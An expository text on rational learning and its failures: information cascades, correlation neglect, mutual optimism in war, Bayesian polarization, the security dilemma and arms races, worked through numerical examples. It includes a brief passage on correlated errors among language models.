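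Each person in the queue makes the best choice available, but the group does worse than it could. If the first 101 people agreed to follow their own signals, everyone after them could follow the majority and be right about 98% of the time instead of 69%. The first 101 would be right 60% of the time instead of up to 69%, but the better results of a few dozen later people would make up for that loss.

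People in a cascade have no good reason to be very confident. Anyone who understands how it began knows that it has only a 69% chance of being right, so a cascade is easy to break. Even after a thousand people have adopted, if a public signal that is right 60% of the time points the other way, the next person with an unfavourable private signal will put the chance that adopting is right at 50% and can act on their own signal.

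A cascade can start because Carol has only two actions, so her choice doesn't show how close she came to choosing differently. If people could buy any quantity of the product, and each bought an amount that rose steadily with their confidence, every purchase would reveal the buyer's signal and later people would learn the truth. But a wide choice of actions is not always enough. In Banerjee's model, people choose any number between 0 and 1 but are paid only for hitting θ exactly, so they gain nothing by adjusting a choice slightly, and the crowd can settle on a wrong number. The 60% limit on the signals also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that with two states and two actions, people are sure to learn the truth eventually only if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be. Without a limit, someone eventually gets evidence strong enough to go against the crowd.

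### Copying in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had people guess in turn which of two urns the experimenter was using. Each person saw a private draw from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow them. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and also observed substantial cascades.

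People in a cascade may agree only because their signals do, so a cascade doesn't prove that they reason like Carol. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. The rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better than Bayes' rule did. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments and also found that people relied too much on their own signals. On average, they went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were higher than two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. Most people followed their own signal even when going against it was the better choice.

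This estimate was probably too harsh. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that it relied on how accurate the signals happened to be in the data, while participants knew the true accuracy and had to go by that. Using the true accuracy and 30,683 decisions, most of them from the same experiments, the comment found that people made the right choice 60% of the time when they should have gone against their own signal, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. Their choices earned 87% of the highest possible expected payoff when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. A single experiment by the same researchers, with almost 20,000 observations, found hardly any tendency to favour one's own signal.

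People therefore copy somewhat less than they should, though the size of this bias is uncertain. The bias costs the person who has it but can help those who come later. With an unfavourable signal, Carol faces odds of only 1.5 to 1 that her signal is wrong. If everyone insisted on two to one, she would follow her signal and so reveal it. A cascade would then start only when one side had a lead of three signals instead of two, and the chance of a wrong one would be

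1 / (1 + 1.5³) ≈ 23%

as long as people knew this habit of their predecessors and allowed for it.

### Counting one source several times

A cascade produces weak evidence that looks strong to anyone who does not know how it formed. Suppose an outsider sees ten people adopt the product in a row. Only the first two choices reveal signals, so the chance that the product is good is 69%. An outsider who treats all ten choices as independent signals multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and gets 98%. Economists and psychologists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. It differs from overinference from a single weak signal because the outsider may judge the strength of each signal correctly and still go wrong by counting the same signals more than once.

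The mistake can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose three newspapers report that a bank is in trouble, and two independent analysts report that it is sound. Each report is right 60% of the time, and a depositor initially thinks both possibilities are equally likely. If the newspapers have separate sources, she has three reports of trouble against two of soundness, and should put the probability of trouble at 60%. If the newspapers all rely on the same source, their reports count as one, and the probability falls to 40%. A depositor who wrongly assumes that the sources are separate will therefore expect trouble when the bank is probably sound. Thousands of depositors who read the same newspapers and assume the same thing will all make this mistake on the same day.

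Even careful estimates can repeat the same information. Suppose each of a hundred investors combines the public report with private research in the right proportions, one-fifth to four-fifths. When an observer averages their estimates, the errors in the private research mostly cancel, but one-fifth of the average still comes from the report. Because the report has a typical error of 2, the average has a typical error of about 0.4. If the observer had weighted all the original signals by their accuracy, the report would have counted for almost nothing and the error would have been 0.1. She can read the report too, so if she knows how the investors made their estimates, she can remove the report's contribution from each one before averaging and eliminate nearly all of the excess error.

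An observer may even be the source of the repeated signal she sees. Morris and colleagues warn that a central bank looks to markets for information about the economy while also trying to shape what the markets believe. The more it succeeds in shaping their beliefs, the more it sees only its own views in the markets.

The cascade experiments suggest some limits to correlation neglect. If participants had treated every earlier guess as a new signal and weighed their own signals correctly, they would have copied too much, but on average they copied too little. The card experiments showed that people also tend to underrate the number of signals when they see several at once, which would partly offset the double counting. However, laboratory participants know who guessed in what order and what each could see, while a depositor who reads three newspapers rarely knows as much about how the story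 spread.

Asking several language models the same question may also amount to counting one source several times, because their errors often coincide. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote's lower score could be due to the weaker models it included, but the matching wrong answers are direct evidence of shared error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. If their errors are equally large, averaging the three models reduces the typical error by only 8%, whereas averaging three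 people with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 32%. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because all forecasters tend to do badly when an event is surprising. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often other models' wrong answers coincide on that question. Using better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

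### Two opponents who both expect to win

Depositors who read the same newspapers are all wrong in the same direction, but opponents can each expect to win a war that only one of them can win. This *mutual optimism* is a less obvious cause of war than it first seems, because each side's willingness to fight is a signal that a rational opponent should take into account.

Suppose North and South both claim a territory worth 1. The stronger side would win a war and take the whole territory, and each is equally likely to be the stronger. Each government has a private assessment of which side is stronger, and that assessment is right 70% of the time. A war would do 0.1 of damage to each side, and without a war they split the territory equally. Now suppose each government's assessment is that its own side is stronger. Both put their own chance of winning at 70%, so the two chances add up to 140%.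 War seems to be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to each side, more than the 0.5 it gets from peace.

Suppose for now that war breaks out only if both governments choose it. North's choice then matters only when South also chooses to fight, just as a juror's vote to convict matters only if the other juror votes the same way. South would fight only if its own assessment were favourable. North should therefore decide as if it had seen both assessments, which cancel out and leave it with a 50% chance of winning. War is worth only 0.4 at those odds, so North should stay at peace. South should reason the same way.

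This conclusion also holds for other numbers. Whatever the two sides know, war leaves them a total of 0.8 to divide and peace leaves them 1. Across all the cases in which both choose to fight, their average gains from fighting therefore sum to −0.2. At least one side loses on average in those cases, so that side is wrong to fight in at least some of them. Rational opponents with the same prior would not both choose a costly war that either could prevent by declining.

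The weakest assumption is that a war needs the consent of both sides. Suppose instead that either side can start one by attacking, and that both must decide at the same moment. North's attack then brings war whatever South's assessment is, so North can no longer assume that South is willing to fight. If North's own assessment is favourable, it expects 0.6 from attacking. If it holds back, there is a 42% chance that South attacks anyway, which leaves North with 0.4 on average, and a 58% chance of peace, which gives it 0.5. North therefore expects only 0.46 from holding back, so it attacks. A government with an unfavourable assessment does better by holding back.

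It is then stable for each side to attack whenever its own assessment is favourable. In 21% of cases both attack, each 70% sure of winning. Each would lower its estimate to 50% on learning that the other had attacked, but by then the war has begun. War occurs in 79% of cases, including those in which only one side attacks, and each country gets 0.42 on average, compared with 0.5 if neither ever attacked. Rational opponents can therefore both be optimistic when they go to war, if either can start it alone.

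If North and South compared their assessments beforehand, they would see any conflict between them. But if South believed every claim North made about its strength, North would have an incentive to claim a favourable assessment whether or not it had one, so South has reason to doubt North's claims.

The argument against mutual optimism also depends on the two governments starting from the same prior. Suppose they have no private assessments, but each has always believed that its own soldiers are better and puts its chance of winning at 70%. Each knows that the other disagrees. North then learns nothing new from South's willingness to fight, because it already knew what South believed and thinks South is mistaken. Both can openly choose war and remain confident, though one can still ask where their different priors came from and whether they have good grounds for them.

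Finally, real governments may only partly draw the right inference. The cascade experiments give some reason to expect this, since people often put too little weight on what other people's choices reveal, though guessing an urn in an experiment is very different from deciding whether to go to war. In the earlier case, where war requires both sides to choose it, North might treat South's willingness to fight as a signal that is right 60% of the time instead of 70%. North would then lower its estimated odds of winning from 2.33 to 1.56, which is a 61% chance. War would seem to be worth 0.51, just above the 0.5 North gets from peace, so North would choose to fight. South would too if it discounted North's willingness by the same amount.

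## How can the same signal push two observers in opposite directions?

Two people can see the same public signal and end up further apart, each surer of what they already thought. This is more puzzling than disagreement between opponents with different private assessments, who have an obvious reason to disagree. Bayes' rule prevents such divergence only under narrow conditions, which two careful people can easily fail to meet.

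### When two Bayesians have to move together

Suppose North's defence minister puts the chance that South is hostile at 60%, and the foreign minister puts it at 40%. South then calls up its reservists, which both ministers consider twice as likely if South is hostile as if it is not. Both double their odds, so their estimates rise to 75% and 57%. Because they use the same likelihood ratio for any signal, their estimates either both rise or both fall. The gap between them can still widen. If they had started at 10% and 50%, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 would have raised their estimates to 25% and 75%, widening the gap from 40 to 50 percentage points.

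Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, prove that this holds for a state with any finite number of ordered values, such as the number of brigades South has near the border. They say two people *polarize* if the one with the higher belief moves up and the one with the lower belief moves down. A belief moves up if the probability of "at least one brigade", the probability of "at least two" and so on each rise or stay the same.

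The proof starts from the extreme values. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a value only if the signal is more likely under that value than on average under the person's prior. The lower observer can move down only if the lowest value loses no probability and the highest gains none, so the signal must be at least as likely under the lowest value as under the highest. The higher observer can move up only if the signal is at least as likely under the highest value as under the lowest. Both can happen only if the signal's likelihood is the same under the two extremes and equal to its average under each observer's prior. Neither observer then changes the probability of either extreme. The same argument applies to the next values inward, until no value is left whose probability could have changed.

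Averages can still move apart. Suppose one analyst assigns probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10% to zero, one and two brigades, and another assigns 10%, 50% and 40%. A satellite image then rules out exactly one brigade. The first analyst's average falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the second's rises from 1.3 to 1.6. But the first analyst's probability of two brigades also doubles, from 10% to 20%, so her beliefs have not moved down in the theorem's sense. Baliga and colleagues point out that earlier examples of Bayesian polarization, by Avinash Dixit and Jörgen Weibull, were of this weaker kind.

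### What does a military exercise mean?

The theorem assumes that the observers agree on how likely the signal is in each state. They may disagree if the signal also depends on something else they don't know.

Suppose that South holds a large exercise near the border in some years, and that the ministers are unsure of its military doctrine. Under one doctrine, a hostile South uses exercises to prepare an attack and a peaceful South avoids them so as not to alarm anyone. Under the other, a hostile South keeps quiet to preserve surprise and a peaceful South exercises to deter its neighbours. The ministers agree on the chance of an exercise in each case:

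| Doctrine | South hostile | South peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises prepare attacks | 80% | 20% |
| Exercises deter attacks | 20% | 80% |

The defence minister starts out 60% sure that South is hostile and is 90% sure of the first doctrine. For him, the chance of an exercise is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if South is hostile and 0.26 if it is peaceful, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. The foreign minister starts out 40% sure that South is hostile and is 90% sure of the second doctrine, so her ratio is 0.35. When South holds an exercise, both apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet his belief that South is hostile rises to 81% and hers falls to 19%.

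The ministers' disagreement grows as they watch more exercises. If South holds exercises in about 80% of years, both ministers eventually conclude that either South is hostile and uses them to prepare attacks, or South is peaceful and uses them to deter attacks. The defence minister initially gave these combinations probabilities of 0.54 and 0.04, so he ends up 93% sure that South is hostile. The foreign minister ends up at 7%. To agree, they need separate evidence about South's doctrine, such as a captured training manual.

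Doubt about a source's reliability is less divisive than doubt about what an act means. If an unreliable source reports at random, and its reliability has nothing to do with South's intentions, doubt moves the likelihood ratio toward 1 but cannot move it past 1. The ministers then revise their beliefs in the same direction, but by different amounts.

### Small doubts and endless evidence

The ministers disagreed strongly about South's doctrine. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that a much smaller doubt can prevent agreement, even after an unlimited number of public signals.

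In the standard theory, two people who know how informative the signals are will eventually learn the state and agree. Suppose instead that one person is 99% sure the signals are right almost exactly 70% of the time, and another is 99% sure the figure is almost exactly 71%. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals are unrelated to the state. In the long run, 70% of the signals favour state A. The first person sees what she expected and becomes practically certain of A. The second expected 71% if the state was A and 29% if it was not, and after enough signals he cannot attribute the difference to chance. He concludes that the signals are unrelated to the state and returns to his prior.

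If the two observers' priors for A are 1/3 and 2/3, their final beliefs differ by at least 1/3, whatever share of the signals favours A. Before the first signal arrives, each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

It can make sense to distrust evidence that is too far from what one expected. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for nuclear residue. Residue at one site suggests a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites looks like proof. If the inspectors find it everywhere in the country, they should start to suspect that their instruments are faulty.

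This result is about the very long run. It takes thousands of signals to tell 70% from 71%, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the doubt is small, the two people's beliefs will be close for a long time before they separate. The result also depends on the form of the doubt. In one standard family of models, lasting disagreement survives as the doubt shrinks if large surprises remain fairly probable, but not if their probability falls as quickly as in a normal distribution. The result therefore gives us reason to doubt that long experience always produces a common prior, but it is less useful for explaining why two governments disagree about last week's troop movements.

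### Learning that two questions go together

The ministers moved apart on South's intentions and, slightly, on its doctrine. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) examines such splits, in which two Bayesians polarize on every question at once.

In his example, the best policy on the economy may be liberal or conservative, and so may the best policy on immigration. Lena leans liberal on both issues and Hugo leans conservative. They then learn from a signal that the two answers match. The signal is equally likely whether both answers are liberal or both are conservative.

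| Best policies (economy, immigration) | Lena before | Lena after | Hugo before | Hugo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal, liberal | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal, conservative | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative, liberal | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative, conservative | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

Lena's probability that the liberal policy is best on the economy rises from 5/8 (3/8 + 1/4) to 3/4, while Hugo's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. The same happens on immigration. The mixed cases, which the signal rules out, had supported the two answers equally on each issue and so kept both people moderate. Of the two matching cases that remain, Lena already thought the liberal one three times as likely as the conservative one. If Lena and Hugo had instead learned that the answers differ, both would have ended up at 1/2 on each issue.

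Lena and Hugo still move in the same direction on some questions that combine the two issues. Both double the probability that the conservative policy is best on both issues, and both lower the probability that it is best on at least one. Danenberg proves that no single signal can make two Bayesians polarize on both the separate questions and all such combined ones. A pollster who asks about each issue separately could therefore find a large split that partly disappears when the questions are combined.

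He also shows that, with two issues and two possible answers to each, information that the answers match is the only kind that can permanently polarize people on both issues. Evidence that clearly favours one side cannot do this. He suggests that voters may learn from public debate which positions belong together, but his result shows only that rational voters could polarize this way, not that actual voters did.

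### Neutral news and a dislike of ambiguity

Baliga and colleagues' own explanation of polarization assumes that the observers agree on exactly what every signal means but dislike ambiguity. Suppose the state is either 0 or 1. A person names a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the state. If she names 1/2, she loses 1/4 in either state, so not knowing the odds doesn't affect her loss. An ambiguity-averse person therefore moves her answers towards 1/2. Before she sees a signal, she plans which number to name after each possible one, and she keeps to the plan.

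Suppose a high signal appears 81% of the time in state 1 and 9% of the time in state 0, a low signal appears 9% of the time in state 1 and 81% of the time in state 0, and a neutral signal appears 10% of the time in both. The neutral signal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a Bayesian would ignore it. But if the model's measure of ambiguity aversion is 1, a person who initially gives state 1 a probability of 80% moves up to 88% after a neutral signal, and a person who starts at 20% moves down to 12%.

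The first person's belief in state 1 grows stronger because she was relying on the signal to correct her if she was wrong. Before it arrives, her expected loss in state 0 is 0.15, because she will probably see a low signal and name a low number. After a neutral signal, that loss rises to 0.44. The larger loss gives her a new motive to abandon her plan and move towards 1/2. Her planned answer remains her best choice only if she believes more strongly in state 1, and Baliga and colleagues take this stronger belief as her posterior. Her behaviour changes too, since she names 0.66 after a neutral signal but would have named 0.61 if no signal had been coming.

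Everyone in the model moves the same way after the strongest signal in either direction, so only signals of middling strength can split them. Baliga and colleagues apply this to an experiment that John Darley and Paget Gross published in 1983. Some participants were told that a child came from a rich background and others that she came from a poor one. All of them then watched the same film, in which she answered some test questions correctly and others incorrectly. The first group raised its estimate of her ability and the second lowered its estimate. Ambiguity aversion could produce this result, but so could giving the richer child the benefit of the doubt. Ambiguity-averse people who split this way depart from Bayes' rule to carry out the plan they judged best, so whether the split is irrational depends on whether disliking ambiguity is a mistake, which has long been disputed.

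### Remembering the interpretation instead of the evidence

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) describes a simpler process that does involve an error. People interpret an ambiguous signal when they see it, and afterwards remember only their interpretation.

Their numerical example fits the two ministers if the defence minister starts at 75% and the foreign minister at 25%. Clear reports about South are right two thirds of the time, so each one should double or halve the odds that South is hostile. Ambiguous reports are equally common whether South is hostile or peaceful, so they should change nothing. However, each minister records an ambiguous report as a clear one that supports his or her current belief.

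| Report | Defence minister | Foreign minister | Correct belief, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 86% | 40% | 40% |
| Ambiguous | 92% | 25% | 40% |
| Ambiguous | 96% | 14% | 40% |
| Reassurance | 92% | 8% | 25% |
| Warning | 96% | 14% | 40% |
| Ambiguous | 98% | 8% | 40% |
| Warning | 99% | 14% | 57% |

Three of the four clear reports were warnings, yet the foreign minister is less worried than when she started. With clear reports of this quality, the ministers can disagree forever if more than a quarter of all reports are ambiguous, because a minister who is wrong then counts more reports as supporting the error than as contradicting it.

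When someone must act at once on an ambiguous report, their best guess is to interpret it in line with what they already believe. The minister's mistake is to treat that guess as new evidence afterwards, which counts the existing belief again with every ambiguous report. The depositor makes a similar mistake by counting one source several times.

This error also makes the order of the reports matter. Suppose two ministers both start at 50%. One receives a warning, then three ambiguous reports, then a reassurance, and ends up at 89%. The other receives the reassurance first and the warning last, and ends up at 11%. A Bayesian who remembered the reports themselves would be at 50% in both cases. Changing the order of the evidence is therefore one way to distinguish this error from the rational disagreements above.

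Fryer and colleagues tested the idea on 608 people recruited online. Participants rated their belief that the death penalty deters murder, or that human activity causes rising temperatures, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read six short summaries of real research on the topic, which earlier readers had judged favourable, unfavourable or in between. They rated what each summary showed, without being able to go back to it, and then stated their belief again. They then repeated this for the other topic.

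Prior beliefs clearly affected the ratings. People with the most opposed priors differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they read the summaries. This first step is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a person should use what she already believes to judge an unclear text. The model's distinctive prediction is about how beliefs change afterwards, and 55.1% of participants moved further from the average belief on at least one topic.

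That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it combines two topics. On each topic taken separately, the share was 32.9%. If movements on the two topics were independent, about 55% of people would move away on at least one, which is what happened. Some of this movement may also have occurred because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice. Beliefs about climate change became significantly more spread out, but beliefs about the death penalty did not. People also seemed to skew their reading of evidence that agreed with them towards their own view, while their priors had little effect on how they read evidence against it, which does not fit the model. Fryer and colleagues also accept that a Bayesian who was uncertain about additional things could have produced the same data.

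### The death penalty experiment of 1979

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment two purported studies of whether it deters crime. Each student read one study that supported their view and one that contradicted it. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and reported that their beliefs had become stronger.

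The first of these findings, biased reading, has held up better than the second, polarization. Fryer and colleagues again found biased readings in a sample more than twelve times as large, using real research and participants who weren't selected for strong opinions. But they found no significant increase in the spread of beliefs about the death penalty itself. Earlier follow-ups, which they also summarise, had mixed results. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues found that the amount of polarization depended on whether researchers measured it from participants' own reports of changing their minds or from what participants later wrote. In 1996, Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found that some people polarized while others engaged more with the arguments.

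The students' preference for the study that agreed with them is also weak evidence of irrationality. They did not know whether the death penalty deters crime or which research methods to trust. Someone with good reasons to believe in deterrence has some reason to suspect a flaw in a study that finds no deterrence. It would be a mistake to later treat that suspicion as separate evidence for deterrence, but the students' ratings of two studies cannot show whether they made this mistake.

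## When does an ambiguous act provoke an attack neither side wanted?

North's two ministers can disagree about South's exercises for years without much harm. But a government that fears a surprise attack may have to act on its reading of an exercise within hours. If its neighbour is just as afraid, the two countries can go to war even though both prefer peace. John Herz and Herbert Butterfield described this problem, the *security dilemma*, in the early 1950s. When a country arms for its own safety, its neighbours feel less safe and arm too, which leaves all of them in more danger.

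In 1960 Thomas Schelling gave the example of an armed homeowner who confronts an armed burglar. Each is tempted to shoot because he thinks the other may be about to. In the 1970s Robert Jervis added that the danger of an attack depends on whether weapons and geography favour attack or defence, and on how each side reads the other's intentions.

### How much mistrust can peace survive?

Acemoglu and Wolitzky study the dilemma with the game that North and South played earlier. Mutual peace gives each side 1, mutual hostility gives each 0, and a country that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets g while the neighbour loses l. Some countries are always hostile, and the rest are "normal" and have these payoffs. *Mistrust*, μ, is the probability each country assigns to its neighbour being the always-hostile kind.

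Suppose both countries move at the same time and each expects a normal neighbour to keep the peace. The chance that the neighbour will be peaceful is then 1 − μ. The earlier rule for how high this chance must be becomes a limit on mistrust, and peace is the better choice as long as

μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

With g = 0.5 and l = 1, the limit on μ is 1/3. At μ = 0.4, the only stable outcome is that both countries attack, and there is a 36% chance that both are normal and fighting a war neither wanted. Below 1/3, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because two normal countries that expect an attack from each other will still attack.

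A larger g or l lowers the limit. Mistrust often comes from past violence. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research on Uganda that found exposure to ethnic conflict in the early 2000s reduced people's trust in others.

### When one side can misread the other

North now moves first. South sees a signal of what North has done and then chooses its own action. A hostile act always looks hostile, but South misreads a peaceful act as hostile with probability π, an error called a *misperception*.

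Let μ be 0.1 and π be 0.05, and suppose that a normal North keeps the peace. South can then see a hostile act for two reasons. Either North really is hostile (probability 0.1), or North is normal and South has misread it (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045). South's belief that North is hostile rises to

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)π) = 0.1 / 0.145 ≈ 0.69

This is more than twice the limit of 1/3, so a normal South attacks, although there is a 31% chance that its neighbour has done nothing wrong. North knows this risk but still keeps the peace, because doing so earns it 0.71 on average. An attack would earn it 0, since South would see the attack and respond.

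If South's equipment is much worse and π is 0.24, a hostile reading raises its belief only to 0.32. This is just under 1/3, so South ignores the alarm and two normal countries stay at peace. With μ still at 0.1, the danger changes with π as follows:

| Chance of misreading a peaceful act (π) | Belief in hostility after a hostile reading | South's response | Chance that South attacks a normal, peaceful North |
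|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | attacks | 1% |
| 5% | 69% | attacks | 5% |
| 20% | 36% | attacks | 20% |
| 24% | 32% | keeps the peace | 0% |

The danger is greatest when π is just below 22%. At that level, the alarm is often false but still reliable enough that South has to act on it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this "so-so signals are worst", a point the political scientist James Fearon also stressed in a 2020 working paper.

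A poor signal still hurts South because, when South ignores its alarms, it has no defence in the 10% of cases in which North is hostile. South's average payoff therefore falls steadily as the signal gets worse, from 0.88 at π = 5% to 0.81 at 20% and 0.80 at 24%. North's falls from 0.71 to 0.44 and then jumps to 0.80. If π is above about 4%, two normal countries would do better in total if South agreed in advance to ignore every alarm, but South has no reason to keep that promise once an alarm sounds. At π = 20%, each country makes its best choice, yet together they do much worse than they could with the same information.

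These results assume that South knows π. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that researchers understand π less well than mistrust, and can only speculate that misperception is more likely between groups with little shared history, or in covert and cyber operations. If South knows only that π is between 5% and 30%, its belief after a hostile reading could be anywhere from 69% to 27%, so it can't use the model to decide whether to attack.

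Moving in turn can also protect the peace. At μ = 0.4, war was certain when both sides moved at once. If North moves first and π is 0.05, it keeps the peace at any level of mistrust below 47%. North can no longer surprise South, so it cannot gain g, and if South correctly sees a peaceful act, it knows that North is normal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that moving in turn makes peace easier to sustain as long as π is below g/(1 + l), which is 25% here.

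### How fear spreads from a few aggressors

With these payoffs, a normal country can stay peaceful despite a 10% chance that its neighbour is hostile. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show that a much smaller chance can end the peace if countries differ in how reluctant they are to arm.

In the model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, which may be political or moral as well as financial, but not the other's. Suppose, for example, that every cost from 0 to 80 is equally likely. A government that stays unarmed while the other builds loses 100. A government that builds alone gains 4, minus its cost. Governments with a cost below 4 will therefore build regardless of what the other does. These are 5% of governments, and the rest would prefer that nobody built.

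A government with a cost of 8 would stay unarmed if it were sure of the other. But it faces a 5% chance of losing 100, so it builds too. If the other government builds with probability p, building is the better choice for any government whose cost is below

4(1 − p) + 100p

When p is 5%, this limit is 8.8, and 11% of governments have a cost below that. If those 11% build, the limit rises to 14.6 and the share of governments below it rises to 18%. The next shares are 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, and after one more step every government builds. If a government gained only 0.04 by building alone, one in 2,000 would be an aggressor of this kind. The chain would then take 27 steps instead of eight, but every government would still end up armed.

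The chain can run to the end only if there are enough governments with fairly low costs. Let F(c) be the share of governments with a cost of c or less, and d the loss from being caught unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone must arm, however few the aggressors, if

F(c) × d ≥ c

for every possible cost c. In the example, half the governments have a cost of 40 or less, and half of 100 is more than 40. Now suppose low costs are rarer, so that F(c) is (c/80)² and only a quarter have a cost of 40 or less. The condition then fails, and the chain can stop when only 0.3% of governments have armed.

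Both sides also have to be uncertain. If everyone knew that North's cost was 30, South would arm only if it were among the 5% of governments that are aggressors. That risk is too small to make North arm, so the chain would never begin. The chain may also stop early, because most people seem to reason only a few steps ahead in games like the electronic mail game. If governments stopped after three steps, only 27% of them would arm.

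### When unenforceable talk can help

The two governments could talk before they decide. But nobody can enforce what they promise, and each wants the other to stay unarmed whatever it plans to do itself. Both therefore seem to have every reason to claim to be peaceful, which would make the claim worthless. Baliga and Sjöström find a way around this. In the example where 5% of governments are aggressors, it divides governments into three groups:

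| Group | Cost of building | Share of governments | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 15.2 | 19% | "I am a dove" |
| Fairly tough | 15.2 to 28.7 | 17% | "I am a hawk" |
| Normal | above 28.7 | 64% | "I am a dove" |

If both governments claim to be hawks, neither builds weapons. If one claims to be a hawk and the other a dove, both build weapons. If both claim to be doves, the normal governments stay unarmed and the very tough ones build weapons.

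No government gains by sending a different message. A normal government that claimed to be a hawk would end up in an arms race with every dove. A very tough government lies because it wants to build weapons while the other side doesn't. A fairly tough government cares most about matching the other side, since it dislikes both being caught unarmed and buying weapons it doesn't need. It claims to be a hawk because it then learns exactly what the other side will do.

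The hawkish message also breaks the chain of fear, because the fairly tough governments send it and so are no longer among the doves. After two dovish messages, a normal government thinks there is a 23% chance that the other is lying. That risk would lead governments with costs of up to 26 to arm, but every normal government has a cost above 28.7. Neither side arms in 44% of cases, whereas without talk both always arm. If only one government in 2,000 is an aggressor, neither side arms in 90% of cases under the same arrangement.

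These messages work only if both sides understand them in this way. There is always another stable outcome in which nobody believes the messages and everyone arms. Governments that trust the messages can also be harmed. Baliga and Sjöström count Hitler among the insincere doves because in 1935 he signed a naval agreement with Britain that he did not intend to respect. Talk also cannot fix a faulty warning system, which was the problem in one of Schelling's models, where each side feared that a false alarm would make the other attack. Nor does it help if the advantage of striking first is so large that each side would attack even a neighbour it knew to be peaceful.

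### When fear makes a country back down

Fear has the opposite effect in some conflicts. Suppose North and South both claim an empty valley. If only one sends troops, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they share the valley and get 0.5 each. If both do, they fight a war and each gets −1. Let p be the probability that South sends troops. North's expected payoff is 1 − 2p if it sends troops and 0.5(1 − p) if it stays home, so it should send them only if p is *below* 1/3. In the security dilemma with g = 0.5 and l = 1, North should attack only if the probability that South attacks is *above* 1/3. News that makes South look more aggressive can therefore lead North to attack in the security dilemma but stay home in the valley game.

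*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) calls hostile acts, in economists' terms, strategic complements if one side's hostility makes the other more hostile, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other hold back. Wars that nobody wants can happen in both cases. If North and South behave alike in the valley game, each sends troops one time in three, so they clash one time in nine.

The same survey cites the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s as an example. France and Britain sent expeditions and built forts there to claim land. According to the historian the survey draws on, neither government wanted a war. Decisions by local commanders led the two sides' forces to clash, and neither could then back down.

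A show of strength may therefore calm one opponent and alarm another. During the Cold War, some people argued that the United States should be friendly to the Soviet Union to prevent misunderstandings. Others wanted it to be tough enough to deter an opponent that might want to attack. *Arms Races and Negotiations* assumes that the danger is mutual distrust rather than a desire to attack, so it cannot settle which view was right.

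### How often do two peaceful sides fight?

Jervis thought that spirals of hostility happen partly because leaders don't understand how spirals work. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that suspicion can also grow between leaders who make no mistakes. In his model, each state is either greedy or a security seeker. Private intelligence leaves some states more fearful than others, and no state knows how fearful the other is.

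Suppose greedy states always build up their forces, while security seekers do so only when they are fearful, which is 40% of the time. An observer who thinks a state is 20% likely to be greedy should raise that estimate to 38% after seeing it build up. If two fearful security seekers both build up, each will correctly apply Bayes' rule and become more suspicious of the other.

Restraint is also evidence of a state's motives. In this example greedy states never hold back, so a state that does must be a security seeker. Kydd finds that weak states, and states that stand to lose a lot from arms races and war, are especially likely to hold back to show that they are harmless. The gesture has to carry some risk, because a greedy state would copy a concession with no military value. But it can't be so risky that a security seeker wouldn't make it.

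In a later book, Kydd concluded that tragic spirals between security seekers are probably a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game in which North moves first gives this some support. With μ at 0.1, about 4% of conflicts are between two normal countries when π is 1%. But that share rises to 18% when π is 5% and 46% when π is 20%, so such conflicts are rare only when the signals are very good.

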